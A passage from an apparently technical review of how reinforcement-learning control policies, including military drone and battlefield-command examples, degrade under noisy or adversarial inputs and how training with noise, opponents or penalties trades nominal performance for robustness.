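Here u is the machine's current state, u′ is its next state, and L is the label, the set of events the labelling function has just detected. The drone's machine gives a reward of 1 when the drone transmits its confirmation and no reward before then.

The training algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines, estimates the value of each action separately for each state of the machine, so the agent in effect learns one policy per stage of the mission. If a false label moves the machine to the wrong stage, the agent follows the wrong policy even though its other sensor readings are correct.

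Nodari and Cerutti used two small grid worlds instead of simulating the drone. In both, an agent moves between three rooms and a hallway and sees only the contents of the room it is in. CookieWorld has almost the same structure as the drone's mission. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear in one of the other two, and the agent has to find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, one room displays an instruction that names one of three symbols and sometimes the room in which to collect it. The other two rooms each contain all three symbols. The episode ends when the agent reaches any symbol, with a reward of 1 for the right one and −1 for a wrong one.

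They trained ten agents for each task with correct labels and gave them perfect, hand-made reward machines. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023), a thesis that uses the same grid worlds, reports that every move has a 10 percent chance of a random outcome. The agents had therefore learned to cope with random movements but not with wrong labels.

For the test, Nodari and Cerutti altered each label with a fixed probability, called the noise level. To alter a label, they picked one of its events at random and replaced it with an event drawn from the full list. If they drew the same event, they deleted it from the label. Each agent completed 1,000 episodes at each noise level, for a total of 10,000 per task and level. Episodes were limited to 500 steps.

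| Noise level | CookieWorld: success | CookieWorld: steps to success | SymbolWorld: success | SymbolWorld: steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 35.77 | 100% | 18.59 |
| 1% | 98.28% | 35.96 | 99.91% | 18.64 |
| 5% | 92.02% | 36.54 | 99.44% | 18.87 |
| 10% | 84.24% | 37.23 | 99.30% | 19.13 |
| 20% | 71.86% | 39.34 | 97.97% | 19.75 |
| 30% | 61.35% | 41.35 | 96.58% | 20.49 |
| 40% | 53.13% | 42.94 | 95.35% | 21.37 |
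| 50% | 45.18% | 45.02 | 92.87% | 22.35 |

Judged by success alone, the SymbolWorld agents are far more robust, but they also fail differently. Every failure in CookieWorld was a time-out, with the agent still lacking its cookie after 500 steps. When SymbolWorld agents failed, it was always because they pursued a wrong target, and these failures took about as long as successes (22.65 steps against 22.35 at 50 percent noise).

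In a real mission, operators can see that a drone is overdue if it never reports back, but they get no such warning when it completes the wrong task, and a check based on elapsed time would miss the error. Depending on the mission, completing the wrong task 7 percent of the time could be worse than timing out 55 percent of the time.

### When a false label does harm

The success rates are surprisingly high given how many labels were false. At 5 percent noise, a 36-step CookieWorld episode has about an 84 percent chance (1 − 0.95³⁶) of containing at least one false label. The agent succeeded in 92 percent of episodes, so in roughly three-quarters of all episodes it received a false label and still completed the task. At 50 percent noise, a typical successful run contained about 20 false labels.

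A rough model gives an idea of how many false labels are fatal. Suppose each one ruins the episode with the same probability q, independently of the others. With noise level k, the success rate over 36 steps is then

success = (1 − kq)³⁶

Solving this for q at each of the seven noise levels gives values between 4.4 and 4.8 percent, so about one false label in 22 ruins an episode. This figure hardly changes from 1 to 50 percent noise, which suggests that each episode has only one or two moments when a false label would ruin it. At other times, the machine either does not react to the label or gets another chance to read it correctly. The model is crude because it treats all steps alike and ignores that noise makes episodes longer.

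In SymbolWorld, the critical moment is when the agent first reads the instruction. Nodari and Cerutti point out that if noise changes the instruction at that point, the machine can move to the state for a different target. The agent then pursues that target even if every later label is correct. They attribute the high success rate to the precise timing this error requires, and partly to the larger number of possible events.

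Counting the possible errors supports this explanation. The thesis lists nine events in SymbolWorld besides the agent's location, which makes thirteen if there are four locations. An instruction label contains three events: the room the agent is in, the symbol, and a marker for where to collect it. An altered label becomes a different valid instruction only if the noise replaces the symbol or the marker with one of two alternatives. The probability of this is 2/3 × 2/13, or about 10 percent. Otherwise, the machine recognises no instruction and waits for the next reading. About a quarter of the changes to a different valid instruction do no harm, because the agent can still end up at a permitted symbol.

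If all instructions are equally common and the agent stays in the room until it has one, the failure rate should be 1.9 percent at 20 percent noise and 7.0 percent at 50 percent. The measured rates were 2.0 and 7.1 percent. Nearly all the damage therefore seems to come from the few steps when the agent reads its instruction. Random noise rarely produces the error needed to mislead the agent at that moment, so the SymbolWorld curve does not measure robustness against deception.

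The experiment may also understate the harm from ordinary detector errors, because the noise procedure alters each label independently, so a second look usually corrects the first. A real detector that mistakes a coat on a hook for a person will probably make the same mistake at the next step. The grids are tiny, and Nodari and Cerutti do not report how much the ten agents differed. The reward machines were also perfect, whereas developers of a real system might get a stage of the mission wrong or have to learn the machine from noisy data. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a remedy for the problem of learning from noisy data. The experiment is good evidence that the weakness exists and depends on the task, but it cannot show how often a real drone would fail.

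### A battlefield commander under worst-case errors

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger system with errors chosen to harm its performance. Command and control is the military term for directing forces. The policy, developed with the US Army Research Laboratory, directs a simulated blue force against a red force in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with maps and units adapted to resemble real ones. In the TigerClaw scenario, which Army experts designed, the blue force must cross a dry riverbed and defeat the defenders on the other side. In the NTC scenario, it defends Fort Irwin in California.

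The policy receives a 256 × 256 pixel map image and 287 numbers that describe the units and the state of the game. It gives orders to five groups of units in turn. A group can do nothing or move to one of nine areas of the map and attack any enemy in range on the way. The policy earns 10 points for each red unit destroyed and loses 10 for each blue one. In TigerClaw, it also earns 10 points for each unit that crosses the riverbed and loses 10 for each that retreats across it.

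Dabholkar and colleagues trained policies on accurate inputs with two algorithms, PPO and A3C. They then ran 100 episodes for each combination of scenario, algorithm and noise budget ε. At each step, they added an error of at most ε to each input value, using full knowledge of the network to calculate errors that would push the policy away from its preferred action. They used an approximation that needed less computation than stronger methods, so worst-case performance could be lower than their curves show.

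In most combinations, the median reward fell steeply at budgets as small as 0.05 and 0.08, and further increases in the budget lowered it by less and less. At small budgets the rewards varied widely between episodes, so some battles still went well. In TigerClaw, with ε = 0.1, blue units often moved back and forth around one spot. The blue aircraft, which were crucial to winning, finished with 2 percent of their health on average, while the red aircraft kept 77 percent.

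The policy failed differently in NTC. The blue force moved away from the enemy instead of engaging it, and lost only slightly more units than in undisturbed battles. The main effect was that more red units survived, so counting only blue casualties would have made the policy seem almost unaffected.

Dabholkar and colleagues also disturbed the two inputs separately. At budgets below 0.5, errors in the map image alone hurt performance about as much as errors in both inputs, and errors in the 287 numbers had little effect. They suggest that the image matters more because it is larger and shows the terrain and the positions of the troops. However, a limit of ε per value lets the test change more than 65,000 pixels but only 287 numbers, so the same budget does not disturb both inputs equally.

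### Are weaker policies more robust?

The A3C policy for TigerClaw was an exception. Even budgets above 0.1 reduced its reward much less than that of the other policies, but it also earned far less than the PPO policy when its inputs were accurate. To test whether the algorithm made the policy less sensitive to noise, Dabholkar and colleagues stopped training another PPO policy after a million steps, when it performed about as well as the A3C policy. The full version trained for about 40 million steps. The partly trained policy was similarly insensitive, so the algorithm is probably not the explanation.

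They propose that the weaker policies have flat outputs, so nearby inputs lead to the same action. To check this, they took one observation, drew 10,000 random points within 0.1 of it, and compared the network's output at each point with its original choice. The two weaker policies' outputs hardly changed, unlike the fully trained policy's. In five further episodes, worst-case errors almost never changed the A3C policy's orders.

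A flat curve shows that a policy is insensitive to noise, but the policy may be insensitive because it ignores useful information. With k = 0, the vehicle on its mark never moves, whatever its sensor reads, so its curve under sensor noise is perfectly flat. It will also never return to the mark if something pushes it away.

The evidence that poor training causes flatness is thin. Random points around a single observation reveal little about the most damaging error, or about other situations. There was only one partly trained policy, in one scenario, and the A3C policy for NTC did suffer from the errors. The A3C policy kept a slightly larger share of its undisturbed reward than the PPO policy at small budgets, but a smaller share at larger ones. Part of the apparent robustness therefore comes from plotting reward in points instead of as a share, since a policy that earns few points has few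 to lose. Dabholkar and colleagues leave the link between robustness and the quality of training to future work.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) trained agents with four algorithms and added random noise to their observations in seven simulated control tasks. The two algorithms with the highest rewards, LZ-SAC and SAC, fell to 28 and 30 percent of their noise-free performance, which were larger percentage drops than those of the other two. But LZ-SAC, which rewards simple, repetitive sequences of actions, still earned the highest reward at every noise level.

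You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, found less sign of a conflict. Their method, which encourages predictable movement over a whole episode, did best without noise on most of eight tasks and also had the highest average score under sensor noise and under action noise. They trained each agent 20 times and report 90 percent confidence intervals. However, they tested sensor noise only up to a standard deviation of 0.1, while Saanum and colleagues went up to 0.5. They also scaled all scores by the best method's result on each task, so their curves do not directly show what share of its own performance each method lost.

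Lower nominal performance sometimes does come with more room for error. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), agents trained with a stronger preference for random actions earned less reward but were better at avoiding failure when the experimenters disturbed their actions. They avoided situations where many of the available actions lead to failure, even when those situations were rewarding. A policy with flat outputs, by contrast, may have gained nothing useful in return for its lower nominal performance.

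Together, these results do not support a rule that better training makes policies fragile. They also show why the percentage of performance lost is a poor basis for choosing between policies. A policy that falls from 90 to 60 percent success loses a third of its performance, and one that falls from 50 to 45 percent loses a tenth, but the first still succeeds more often. The approver should compare policies at the noise level expected on the mission.

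### How curves mislead

A performance curve may be flat because the policy has already failed. Wibowo and colleagues examined published tests of a simulated robotic hand in which testers changed the colours of the scene. One method, VRL3, succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts during training but in none after either an "easy" or a "hard" change of colours. The curve is level between easy and hard, so the failure is visible only by comparison with the result without any change.

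That starting point needs its own test, because training results can be misleading. In the thesis, Nodari also trained agents in Keys World, a harder grid world with locked doors. Most of the agents trained without extra guidance learned to walk into a wall at certain points in the hallway, until random moves made deliberately for exploration freed them. Those moves stopped when testing began, and the agents did worse than in training, even without label noise. Extra action noise might even have improved their results. Without a zero-noise test, Nodari might have blamed the labels for failures that the policy already had.

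A second useful reference is how well the system would do without the noisy sensor. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) describes a robot hand that uses estimates of an object's position. Performance stayed above 60 percent under random errors with a standard deviation of up to 3 centimetres, three times the level used in training. In a task with a syringe, however, large constant offsets pushed performance below that of a policy that sensed only the hand's own joints. Without this reference line, the curve would show a gradual decline, and readers could not tell that switching the sensor off would help.

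An average win rate is least informative at moderate noise, where deciding whether to use an agent is hardest. *CDRL* (2026) tested an ordinary agent at sensor noise levels from 0 to 10, with random disturbances affecting 5 percent of its actions. Its win rate was 0.93 ± 0.04 without sensor noise, 0.54 ± 0.29 at a noise level of 2, and 0.33 ± 0.05 at a level of 5. The average of 0.54 describes few individual runs well, because some still did well while others had nearly collapsed. At high noise the results are similar again because almost all of them are poor.

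Rare but serious failures are even easier to overlook. At 1 percent noise, SymbolWorld's success rate was 99.91 percent, or nine failures in 10,000 episodes. On a graph, that looks the same as 100 percent, but in all nine episodes the agent pursued the wrong target. Plotting a separate curve for each type of failure, on a scale fine enough to show small numbers, avoids this problem. Showing that such failures are acceptably rare takes many more trials than drawing the curve.

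Average reward can hide failures too. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gives results for the HalfCheetah robot with random noise added to its actions. When the noise rose from zero to 0.10, the average reward fell by 39 percent, from 4,609 to 2,813, but the number of falls more than doubled, from 164 to 388. At 0.20 the robot fell 1,659 times on average, ten times as often as without noise. This last level is reported in the text but left out of the results table, because the noise was comparable in size to the corrections meant to prevent falls. The agents were also trained from scratch at each noise level, so the figures show how well the method can adapt to noise. A policy trained without noise might do worse when exposed to the same levels.

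A percentage drop in reward can be meaningless because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. *Optimizing UAV Performance In Adverse Flying Conditions Using Reinforcement Learning* (Chandola, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary student project, reports that a drone's average reward was 6.5 at a noise level of 0.1 and −154 at 0.5, a loss of almost 2,500 percent. Adding a constant 200 points to every episode would make the loss 78 percent without changing how the drone flies. The averages are also poor predictors of the reward for a single flight, because the standard deviation was above 100 at every noise level.

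Comparisons between kinds of noise have a similar problem with units. In Gu and colleagues' tests of PPO on HalfCheetah, which Wibowo and colleagues tabulated, observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the return from 5,751 to 901, while action noise with the same standard deviation reduced it only to 3,790. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) reports that action noise did more damage at matched levels for a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. In that study, however, the sensor noise was a random error in each reading, while the action noise replaced whole actions with random ones, so the same number described two very different disturbances. The noise was also present in training. Neither result shows which kind of noise will do more damage on a mission. Testers can make the comparison useful by expressing each kind of noise as a multiple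 of the level they expect in the field.

The measurements from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with the main finding of the two military studies, which is that policies that do well in clean conditions can lose much of their performance under moderate noise. The newer work has better statistics and more varied tasks, but its experiments were still run in simulation.

Gu and colleagues also confirmed that random noise is a mild test. They used a language model with access to the task, current state and reward to choose false observations for a PPO policy that controlled a four-legged robot. These observations reduced performance more than random errors drawn from the same range, and more frequent interference did more damage. Neither a language model nor the approximation that Dabholkar and colleagues used is guaranteed to find the most damaging error. A policy may therefore score well only because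 the test missed that error, though a low score does prove that the policy can fail within the noise budget.

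## Training a policy to tolerate noise

In a simulator without noise, every reading is correct, so training rewards a policy for responding to each one immediately and fully. These responses do harm when readings are wrong. To counter this, developers usually add random noise and vary the physics during training, train the policy against a simulated opponent that searches for damaging disturbances, or penalise the policy when a small change in its input causes a large change in its action. Each method can lower performance in undisturbed conditions.

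### A worked example

Suppose the vehicle that has to stay on its mark now drifts. At every step a random push with a variance of 1 square metre moves it along a line. Its position sensor makes a fresh random error with a variance of 4, so a typical reading is two metres off. As before, the policy moves the vehicle by k times the reading, in the opposite direction. If x is the true position, v the sensor error and w the push, then

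xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k(xₜ + vₜ) + wₜ = (1 − k)xₜ − kvₜ + wₜ

The pushes and sensor errors are independent, so their variances add. After many steps the variance of the position settles at a value P that a further step leaves unchanged. With W for the variance of the pushes and R for that of the sensor errors,

P = (1 − k)²P + k²R + W, which gives P = (W + k²R) / (k(2 − k))

Without sensor noise in training, R = 0 and the best choice is k = 1. The vehicle then cancels its whole displacement at every step, so only the latest push remains and P = 1. With the real sensor, the same rule gives P = 5, because the vehicle also adds every sensor error to its position.

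With sensor noise in training, R = 4. Setting the derivative of P to zero gives 4k² + k − 1 = 0, so k is about 0.39 and P is 2.56.

| Rule | Variance with sensor noise | Variance without sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, tuned without sensor noise | 5 | 1 |
| k = 0.39, tuned with sensor noise | 2.56 | 1.59 |

Training with noise cuts the typical distance from the mark from 2.24 to 1.60 metres when the sensor is noisy, but raises it from 1 to 1.26 metres when the sensor is perfect, because a cautious rule removes each push more slowly. No single k achieves both 1 metre with a perfect sensor and 1.60 metres with a noisy one.

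Whether to use the hardened rule depends on how accurate the real sensor is. The two rules do equally well when the variance of the sensor error is about 0.78, and the hardened rule does worse when the variance is lower. All these figures describe random errors, and bounding the worst case requires a separate calculation.

### Random noise and varied dynamics

The simplest method makes the simulator less tidy. At the start of each episode, it draws physical properties such as mass, friction or motor strength from a chosen range. At each step it adds random errors to the readings. An ordinary learning algorithm then updates the policy as usual. If ξ stands for everything drawn at random and p for its distribution, the objective is

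maximise over π: the average of J(π, ξ) over ξ drawn from p

Engineers call varying the physics *domain randomisation*. It needs only a simulator with adjustable settings and a choice of p. That choice matters a great deal because p sets how much each condition counts. If half the vehicle's training episodes had a perfect sensor and half had the noisy one, the best k would be 0.5. The variance would be 1.33 without sensor noise and 2.67 with it, so the policy would be slightly worse in each condition than one tuned for that condition alone.

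*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* tests the method on a simulated quadrotor that flies a looping path with a load hanging from a flexible cable. In standard conditions, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to half a metre long. The harder test used a 0.5-kilogram load, a one-metre cable and random forces up to twice as strong. An ordinary PPO policy crashed in 40 percent of the harder flights, and a PPO policy trained with domain randomisation crashed in 12 percent. In standard conditions, the typical tracking error was almost the same, at 7.5 centimetres without randomisation and 7.8 with it. The gain is probably real, but the crash rates are rough, because the paper bases them on 20 flights, which cannot produce a rate of 12 percent.

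Training with sensor noise can substantially reduce a policy's performance when the sensors are clean. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, where a simulated robot used a laser range finder to navigate a ten-metre maze. In noisy episodes, the range readings had errors of up to several metres inside a square zone somewhere in the maze. A PPO policy trained without noise reached its goal in 83 percent of clean episodes but in only 35 percent of episodes with a seven-by-seven-metre zone. Training with three-metre zones raised success with the larger zone to 54 percent but lowered success in clean episodes to 68 percent. For TD3, training with the same noise lowered success at every noise level, including in the clean maze. Adding noise therefore does not guarantee robustness even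 to that noise, and developers have to check the result for their own algorithm.

The wrong kind of noise can make a policy more fragile. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) showed this in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a problem that the control engineer John Doyle published in 1978. The controller of a small unstable system receives only a noisy measurement of one of two state variables. Because the system is linear, engineers can calculate the best possible controller exactly. That controller has almost no *gain margin*, the range of factors by which the machine's response to commands can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. The range is 0.9802 to 1.0007, so a motor 0.1% stronger than the model assumes is enough to destabilise the system. Controllers of this type that receive the full state have provably good margins, so the weakness comes with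 partial observation.

Venkataraman and Seiler then used a simple learning method to search for a policy that did not contain the model's equations. The method started from 30,000 random points and improved each in 100 steps. The best policy came within 8.3 percent of the optimum and had a similarly thin margin, from 0.963 to 1.011. It was fragile because it was close to optimal for the task as stated. Too little data cannot explain the fragility, because they computed the rewards and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from runs.

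Stronger random disturbances in training made the margin smaller on Doyle's problem. The vehicle on its mark shows how this can happen. It stays stable until its motor moves it 2/k times as far as commanded, which is about 5.1 times when k = 0.39. If the pushes in training have a variance of 9 instead of 1, the best k rises to 0.75 and the limit falls to 2.7. With stronger pushes, the best policy corrects more quickly, so a smaller increase in motor strength is enough to make the vehicle unstable.

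Random changes in the machine's response did restore some margin. Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the policy's commands during training by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b. They tried values of b up to 0.4, with 20 training runs at each level. As b increased, the margin grew but performance worsened, and the same happened in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. Both systems are tiny, with policies of four and six parameters, so they cannot show how large the effect is in a deep network. But one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that any noise in training makes a policy more robust in general.

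### Training against an opponent

Random sampling may rarely produce the disturbance that does the most damage. In *adversarial training*, a second learned program searches for it. The objective becomes

maximise over π the minimum over ν of J(π, ν)

where ν is the opponent's rule for choosing disturbances within the noise budget. Training alternates. The developers first hold the opponent fixed and update the policy to raise its return, then hold the policy fixed and update the opponent to lower that return, and repeat. The method needs firm limits on the opponent, which could otherwise make the task impossible, and it needs extra simulation because both programs have to learn.

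Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, compared this method with training on random noise. They simulated a model aircraft with a wingspan of 2.1 metres that had to follow figure-eight paths in gusty wind with noisy sensors. The opponent altered the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments. The researchers used flight data to limit how large the alterations could be and how fast they could change. They trained the other policies with random alterations within the same limits.

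Marquis and colleagues trained four policies for each combination of method and training length, and flew each 1,000 times. The test opponent had trained against a separate conventional controller, so none of the policies had encountered it before.

| Training | Mean path error | Average of the largest error per flight | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 rounds | 4.76 m | 8.50 m | 6.67 |
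| Random, 500 rounds | 4.94 m | 8.81 m | 5.16 |
| Opponent, 100 rounds | 5.83 m | 10.85 m | 5.56 |
| Opponent, 500 rounds | 4.21 m | 6.46 m | 5.01 |

After 500 rounds of training, all four policies trained against an opponent had a smaller mean error than any of the four trained with random alterations. The difference was clearest in the largest errors, which rarely exceeded 15 metres in the best group but occasionally reached 25 metres in the other three groups. Short adversarial training gave the worst results, probably because the policy had to cope with an opponent before it had learned to fly properly.

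Each adversarial round updates two programs, so 500 adversarial rounds use about twice as much simulation as 500 random ones. More simulation alone would probably not have closed the gap, since the random group tracked the path slightly worse after 500 rounds than after 100. A more serious limitation is that the comparison used only disturbances chosen by an opponent, which favours policies trained against one. Marquis and colleagues do not report how the two groups compare under random alterations or with an accurate aerodynamic model, so the experiment does not show how much adversarial training reduces nominal performance, if at all.

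Marquis and colleagues also trained a policy against an opponent for 1,000 rounds. Its mean error was 2.77 metres under an opponent's disturbances and 2.29 metres under random ones, compared with 5.96 and 4.98 metres for the conventional controller. They have yet to run flight tests, and they warn that a different set-up or tuning could change the outcome.

### Penalising abrupt changes of action

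Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the state-adversarial model, also proposed a method that needs no opponent and no extra episodes. At each state the policy visits in training, an algorithm estimates how much the choice of action could change if the reading were off by up to ε. Training then subtracts a penalty for that change:

maximise over π: J(π) − λ × the average over visited states s of [max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))]

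B(s) is the set of readings within the noise budget. D measures how different two sets of action probabilities are, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

For the vehicle, a change of one metre in the reading changes the action by k metres, so a comparable penalty is λk². Training in a simulator with no sensor noise and λ = 3.95 gives k = 0.39, the same rule that training with noise produces. With λ = 1, it gives k = 0.59, and the variance under the real sensor is 2.88 instead of 2.56. Engineers can measure a sensor's error variance, but they have to find the right λ by trial.

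Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such penalties work. They correct a constant in Zhang and colleagues' original bound and prove that

J(π) − J(π under the worst errors) ≤ [2r / (1 − γ)²] × the average of D

Here r is the largest possible reward per step, and D is the share of the action probability that the worst error moves to other actions. Lowering D therefore lowers the bound on the damage, but the bound is very high. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 20,000r, while no two discounted returns can differ by more than 200r. The bound is therefore informative only if the worst errors move less than 1 percent of the probability on average. It justifies using a penalty to lower D, but it gives little assurance about a finished policy.

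Andam and colleagues also let training adjust λ. The developer sets the largest tolerable loss under the worst errors, as a share η of the current return. Training raises λ when the estimated loss exceeds that share and lowers it otherwise. The table compares a fixed λ with an adjusted one on three simulated robots. "Worst" is the policy's lowest average return against three kinds of learned opponent.

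| Robot | Fixed λ: clean | Fixed λ: worst | Adjusted λ: clean | Adjusted λ: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |

The adjustment helped greatly on Walker2d and clearly on HalfCheetah, but on Hopper it reduced the clean return by a third and brought no benefit. Losses can also exceed the developer's tolerance, η. The policy lost 53 percent on Hopper, where η was 20 percent, and 33 percent on Walker2d, where η was 10 percent. Setting a stricter tolerance did not reliably help either. For a related method on HalfCheetah, tightening η from 20 to 10 percent reduced the return under one kind of opponent from 4,680 to 888.

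Training a policy with a penalty takes much less computation than testing its robustness. Training one of these policies took 2 to 3.5 hours. Andam and colleagues used 1,382 processor-hours to test one method on one robot, because they trained 2,328 opponents for the test. Earlier work used between 30 and 216 opponents, so some of its policies may have looked robust only because they were tested against too few.

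Training can also encourage a policy to change its commands smoothly over time. Marquis and colleagues subtracted 0.2 times the squared change in the commands from the reward at every step, because learned policies often switch between extreme commands, which wears out actuators. This penalty slows the response to false readings and real gusts equally. They attribute part of their aircraft's tracking error to the penalty.

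Both penalties penalize any change of action, although a change is sometimes right. When an obstacle lies almost straight ahead, a small difference in its position should decide whether the vehicle passes on the left or the right. A heavy penalty pushes the policy towards a path between the two, which may lead into the obstacle.

### The price in nominal performance

The vehicle cannot gain robustness without losing some performance on clean readings, but Li and colleagues argue that most practical tasks do not require this tradeoff. They consider only errors too small to change which action is best, and show that some policy is then optimal both with clean readings and under the worst such errors. They therefore blame the training method for the loss on their four robots, where worst-case training reduced the return on clean readings by 32 to 72 percent.

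Training improves a policy in small steps, each of which raises its score. The strongest opponent lowers the score of every fragile policy, so training can stop at a poor local optimum, where every path to a better policy first passes through worse ones. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, this happened from about a third of all starting policies.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues weakened the opponent. Instead of looking for the error that lowers the return most, it looks for the one that changes the action probabilities most. On the four robots this alone raised the clean return by 75 to 156 percent compared with full worst-case training, and the worst return rose as well. They then mixed in some ordinary training:

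| Robot | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: worst | Weakened opponent and ordinary training: clean | Weakened opponent and ordinary training: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

The loss of clean return fell to 4 percent on HalfCheetah and 7 percent on Ant, and disappeared on the other two robots. This is strong evidence that poor optimisation caused most of the earlier loss. The worst errors still reduced the policies' return by 34 to 64 percent from its clean level.

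The vehicle does not meet the theorem's condition, so it is not a counterexample. Any error in its position reading changes the best action, if only slightly. The same is true of most machines that choose how far to move or how hard to push, but the best choice between a few options, such as which route to take, often stays the same despite a small error. Developers can therefore recover the performance lost to poor optimisation, but no training method can recover the part lost to missing information.

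Results from different papers are a poor guide to how much performance a policy will lose. Andam and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested Zhang and colleagues' penalty on HalfCheetah with ε = 0.15. The worst return was 3,796 for Andam and colleagues, who report the most robust policy from a search over many settings, and 1,443 for Li and colleagues, who report the median of 17 trained policies. This difference in selection may explain much of the gap. A developer who can run such a search will use the best policy it finds, but should expect a typical training run to do worse.

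### Average or worst case?

Developers who train with random noise and those who train against an opponent disagree about what a policy should be good at.

The argument for training for average performance is that most sensor errors are not deliberate but come from heat, vibration and weather, and the success rate over many missions is an average over such conditions. A policy trained for the worst combination of conditions gives up performance in every ordinary mission to prepare for one that may never occur. Adversarial training is also harder to get right, as the short training runs of Marquis and colleagues showed. In the quadrotor experiment, the policy trained against an opponent crashed in 25 percent of the harder flights, twice as often as the policy trained with domain randomisation, and it also tracked less accurately in standard conditions.

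The first reason to train a policy against the worst case is deception, because nobody can supply the probabilities needed to calculate an average. The second is that random noise rarely produces very harmful errors when a policy has many inputs. For example, a policy's action might depend equally on 100 readings, each of which may be off by up to ε, with an error of ε in one reading shifting the action by one unit. If every error is as large as possible and in the harmful direction, the action shifts by 100 units. Independent errors spread evenly over the same range mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 6 units. Even half of the worst shift is more than eight standard deviations from the mean, so the policy would almost never encounter it when training with random noise. The aircraft's 25-metre errors are a practical example of this problem.

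The experiments on the two sides do not really conflict, because in both cases the training that resembled the test did better. Adversarial training did better when Marquis and colleagues tested with disturbances from an opponent, and randomisation did better when the quadrotor faced a heavier load and stronger random forces.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* proposes a setting in between. The developer simulates several versions of the machine and gives version i the training weight

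wᵢ ∝ ρᵢ × exp(−βhᵢ)

where ρᵢ is its original weight and hᵢ is how well the policy currently does on it. With β = 0 this is ordinary domain randomisation, and with a very large β only the worst version counts. If three equally weighted versions score 10, 9 and 5, then β = 0.5 gives them 7, 11 and 82 percent of the training. Combined with a similar reweighting of outcomes within each episode, the method kept the quadrotor's tracking error at 7.6 centimetres in standard conditions and 9.4 in the harder test, with no crashes. If that figure rests on 20 flights, the true crash rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Nor is every compromise a good one. An older method that trains only on the worst share of episodes crashed in 16 percent of the harder flights and had the largest error in standard conditions.

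Training for average performance is better suited to natural errors whose distribution engineers have measured, while training for the worst case within a stated budget is better suited to deception. A military system usually faces both, which is a reason to combine the two methods. Developers should deliberately choose how much of the training includes an opponent, and record that choice.

### How hardened policies fail

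A policy that plans for the worst case can fail to finish its task, even when its readings are correct. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested agents on a five-by-five grid where each move loses 1 point, hitting a bomb loses 10 and reaching the gold earns 10. Position readings may be off by one cell, so the hardened agent keeps a list of the cells it could be in and takes the action whose lowest value across that list is highest. When every reading was correct, an ordinary agent averaged 7.35 points and the hardened one averaged −687. In about 70 percent of these episodes, the hardened agent was still wandering at the 1,000-step limit, having lost far more points by moving than it would have lost by hitting a bomb. Its list held between three and four cells on average, and when a bomb was near some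 of them, the agent often judged moving towards the gold too dangerous.

Venkatesh and colleagues then kept this agent's learned values and changed only how it chose its actions. When it took the action with the highest value at the reported position, its median score on clean readings returned to about 7. The learned values were therefore mostly sound, and the cautious decision rule caused the paralysis. That rule also provided most of the protection. Against opponents trained for each agent, the hardened agent averaged −435 and the ordinary one −612.

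They also trained an agent on disturbed readings but updated its values in the ordinary way, from the true positions. It scored −564 under attack, about the same as the ordinary agent. Training on disturbed episodes helps little if the updates use clean data, because the agent then learns the values of the clean task.

The paralysis depends on the size of the noise budget. One cell is a large error on a five-cell grid. On a continuous version of the map with a noise budget of a quarter of a cell, the cautious rule lowered the score only slightly with clean readings (from 4.08 points to 3.67) and raised it greatly under attack (from −20.75 to 1.98).

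Training with noise can also make a policy reckless. Wisniewski and colleagues plotted 100 runs of each policy on their maze robot with the largest noise zones. The policy trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times, often because it stopped inside the zone. The policy trained with noise reached the goal 49 times, crashed 51 times and never ran out of time. In a similar test with a camera that went black near the goal, the noise-trained policy drove in circles until it happened to reach the goal.

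This behaviour follows from the reward, which deducted 1 point for either a crash or a time-out, so a policy that could not see would score no worse by driving on than by stopping until time ran out. If the crash penalty had been more than about 2.7 points, with the time-out penalty unchanged, the policy trained without noise would have had the better average score in those 100 runs. For a real vehicle, stopping and waiting for help is usually far better than a collision, and the reward has to reflect that before noise is added to the training.

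A third failure is that a policy may tolerate only the kind of noise it was trained on. In the example of the vehicle with a noisy sensor, if stronger wind raises the variance of the pushes from 1 to 9, the position variance is 15.3 under the hardened rule (k = 0.39) and 13 under the unhardened rule (k = 1), even though the sensor is as noisy as the hardened rule was tuned for. Tuning for sensor noise has made the vehicle worse at handling wind. The delivery drone's good results came at the wind speeds it had trained in, so they don't show how it would handle other disturbances.

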